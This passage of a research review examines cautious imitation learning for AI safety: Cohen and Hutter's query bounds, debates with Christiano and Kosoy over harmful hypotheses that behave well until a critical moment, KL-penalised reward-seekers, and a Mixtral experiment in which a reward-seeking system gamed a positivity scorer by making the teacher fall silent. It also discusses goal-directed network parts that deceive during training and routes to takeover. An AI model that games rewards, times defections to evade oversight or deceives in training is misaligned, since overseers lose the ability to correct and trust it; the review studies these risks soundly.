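As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator itself is never more likely than the agent to take a given action. If it asks the agent with probability $\theta$, the total probability of an action, including when the agent chooses it, is at most $1 + \theta$ times the agent's. If the clerk really says "yes" 70% of the time, the answer is "no" in 33% of cases instead of 30%, exactly 1.1 times as often. The factor for a single action never exceeds 2, and an action the agent would never take does not occur.

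Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, it stays among the leading ones forever with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w$. For $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, that is 99%. They also proved that the imitator asks less and less often. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

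The sum is finite even over infinite time, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. But with two actions and the weights above, $s$ is about $5 \times 10^{19}$, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than anyone could run it and still satisfy the bound.

In a small test, the imitator did much better than the bound. The agent works for a travel agency and picks restaurant features for three clients, with some randomness because they like variety. Each client acts as a judge and leaves once the evidence that the recommendations follow the wrong probabilities exceeds 100 to 1. The imitator started with 531,441 hypotheses about the agent. Over 20 runs of about 12,300 recommendations each, it queried the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

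The 1% chance of losing the true hypothesis is a problem for preventing rare disasters, because nothing limits what the imitator does if that happens. To reduce this chance to $10^{-9}$, a developer would have to lower $\alpha$ to $10^{-12}$, which would make the bound on asking $10^{21}$ times larger. Strong protection against rare disasters could therefore take far more of the agent's time.

Disasters that require many steps are harder to rule out than single actions, because the factors of $1 + \theta$ multiply. Suppose the agent would bring about some event within $t$ steps with probability $p$. The probability that the imitator brings it about while the true hypothesis is among the leading ones is at most roughly

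$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln \dfrac{t^2 s}{27p}\right)^3},$$

leaving out a small correction in the denominator. Because $p$ appears only inside a logarithm, reducing it lowers the bound very slowly. For 1,000 steps and the $s$ above, the bound falls below 1% only if $p$ is less than about $10^{-730{,}000{,}000}$. It therefore gives no practical protection against a disaster that the agent would cause one time in a billion. If $p$ is exactly zero, however, the imitator cannot cause the event unless it has lost the true hypothesis.

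The guarantee also needs the true agent to be among the hypotheses, which the researchers admit is unrealistic in many settings. The developer must estimate $w$ to choose $\alpha$, and other people must respond to an action the same way whether the agent or the imitator took it.

### How many wrong hypotheses?

In the discussion of Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Christiano questioned how often such an imitator would have to ask. He worried about hypotheses that predict the agent perfectly until a critical decision, then predict something catastrophic. Such a hypothesis might describe an intelligent system with its own aims, which could choose to predict wrongly when doing so would best advance them.

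Suppose there are $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, of which one is true and each of the others mispredicts a different decision. Each question to the agent then eliminates only one hypothesis, so the imitator may have to ask about $N$ times. Cohen agreed that the number of questions could grow this way, and said that the bound he had proved was even worse.

They disagreed about how large $N$ might be. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, Christiano would not be surprised if the intended model took 100 bits more than a harmful one. Each extra bit halves a model's starting weight, so the harmful model would start with $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the weight of the intended one.

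Cohen expected the intended model to be simpler, because a harmful one has to predict what the person would do and also compute when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a much more complicated one and then run it.

Cohen also thought that many harmful hypotheses would go wrong at the same few important moments, so one question to the agent would eliminate them all. Christiano objected that a capable system would avoid moments when disagreement was likely to make the imitator ask the agent. Cohen answered that the harmful hypotheses would do better as a group if they spread out their attempts, but that no single one would gain by moving to a less valuable moment.

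Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested a rule that might need fewer questions. Suppose the developer knows that harmful hypotheses have a total weight of at most $\epsilon$. The imitator then acts only if the hypotheses that favour one action outweigh those that favour the other by more than $\epsilon$, and otherwise it asks. Removing all the harmful hypotheses could not change its choice, so their number and when they go wrong don't matter.

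Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for a person whose behaviour is predictable. But he thought harmful hypotheses might have at least $2^{100}$ times the weight of the true one, which would still make the method impractical. He also doubted that it was always safe to stop and ask, because many systems might stop at the same time.

### Using an imitator to restrain another system

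In Christiano's compromise, a system seeks rewards but is penalised for behaving differently from an imitator. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail even if the imitator closely resembles the people it copies.

Suppose people never take some harmful action and the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. The imitator's log loss is only 0.001 nats above the minimum. A reward-seeking system that is penalised for diverging from the imitator incurs no penalty if it behaves exactly like the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite. If the harmful action earns a high reward, the system can take it every time for a penalty of only $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats.

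New situations make this worse. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues analysed an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. When something happens for the first time, the imitator has no evidence against the hypothesis that people will behave quite differently from then on. If describing that change takes 30 extra bits, the hypothesis gets at least about a billionth of the weight of the original one. A reward-seeking system can therefore switch to the new behaviour permanently while diverging from the imitator by only about 30 bits, or 21 nats, in total. This averages 0.00002 nats per action over a million later actions. More training data hardly helps, because there is nearly always some simple event that has not happened yet.

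An experiment with Mixtral, a language model that is now several years old, tested part of this theory. A system played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from Mixtral's predictions could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to make the teacher say nothing, so that the student often said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral. Most of the permitted divergence was used to start this silence, and continuing it added very little. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 10-nat system in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat system in 89%.

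With an allowance of 10 nats, the system can always do something that Mixtral would do in only one conversation out of 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond to a student with repeated silence. The experiment shows a reward-seeking system using up its allowance to move towards a simple behaviour to which the imitator assigned some probability. It does not show that capable systems would find catastrophic strategies.

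Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. A system allowed a distance of 0.001 could add that much probability to whatever earns the most reward, even if the imitator were a perfect copy.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest using the cautious imitator from the 2021 paper. As long as the true hypothesis is among the imitator's leading ones, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the agent would. A system within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the agent, and it cannot do anything the agent would never do. The tradeoff is that the system sometimes has to ask for help or refuse to act. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a large language model.

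The allowance would still have to be small, because a KL limit reliably prevents only what the agent would never do. If the agent causes a disaster one time in a billion, an allowance of 10 nats per run permits the disaster in about 52% of runs, and 20 nats in about 97%, even when the limit is measured from a perfect copy of the agent.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the reward-seeking system itself cautious. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a very bad reward of $-L$ as possible. After a long period of high rewards, trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls to $-1$ or below. With $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough to trigger the handover.

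If $L$ is large enough, the system will not bring about any event with a short description until a mentor has done so. Nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance, but the required $L$ doubles with every additional bit in an event's description. This method therefore protects poorly against harmful properties that are complicated to recognise. It also blocks harmless new actions, cannot run on a real computer in its exact form, and does not stop the system from building a successor without the same restraint.

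An imitator avoids some of these difficulties by not seeking rewards. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes an earlier cautious agent, says that an imitator should also act mostly as its mentor would, though perhaps with a weaker guarantee. The cautious reward-seeker's advantage was that it might outperform the mentor.

### Is advanced imitation probably safe?

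Cohen and Hutter's simple argument does not rule out rare failures. An imitator with a 0.1% chance of taking control of the world would be a terrible imitation on the occasion it did so, but it could still score very well on average. Cohen and Hutter therefore need reasons to think that the imitator's remaining errors would not lead to that outcome, and they answer six arguments that the errors might.

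Cohen and Hutter convincingly answer two arguments about what an imitator would learn from its data. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that an imitator might learn to achieve a goal optimally, because that is simpler to describe than achieving it as a human would. They reply that no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world, so the data clearly contradict this model. Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that a text imitator might conclude it was in a story about an AI takeover and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator would then write what a human author would write, and human authors cannot devise takeover plans that would work.

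Three other arguments concern a part of the imitator that pursues goals. In the version Cohen and Hutter attribute to Yudkowsky (2008), good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and whatever makes those choices might seek more resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in such a part's experience, its choices would have affected only the computation it belongs to, so the simplest explanation of that experience would not include any power over the outside world.

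Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that a planning routine only produces a plan, and that his argument gives no reason why the imitator would carry it out.

The third argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), is that a goal-directed part of the network might predict humans correctly during training so that it could act on its own goals later. They answer that, during training, this part would only approve the output of another part that imitates humans, so training should replace it with something simpler that always approves. They admit that this reply is not decisive, because it depends on how the network is built.

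The sixth argument, from Christiano in 2016, is that an imitator might give serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data in order to influence our world with a well-timed error. Cohen and Hutter say this hypothesis should get much less weight than a direct explanation of the data, because it has to specify everything the direct explanation does and the beings as well. Christiano and Cohen later disagreed about a similar question, whether the intended model is simpler than a harmful one, and did not settle it.

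The replies are strongest if the imitator's errors are uncoordinated. Taking over the world would require a long series of effective actions. If a plan needed 100 particular choices, and each had an independent 1% chance of arising by mistake, the chance of completing it would be $10^{-200}$. The danger comes from a hypothesis, or a part of the system, that coordinates the errors. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think this unlikely, but they do not show that it is as unlikely as it would be with a trusted person.

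The same reasoning gives much less protection against disasters that a single ordinary mistake can cause, such as deleting a hospital's records. The measured error rate therefore matters for these disasters, and the imitator should ask the agent before taking any action that could cause one.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion also applies only to systems trained purely to imitate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues note that developers train the leading language models further with rewards. An imitator may give a harmful behaviour such a low probability that it would hardly ever occur, but reward training can make it common.
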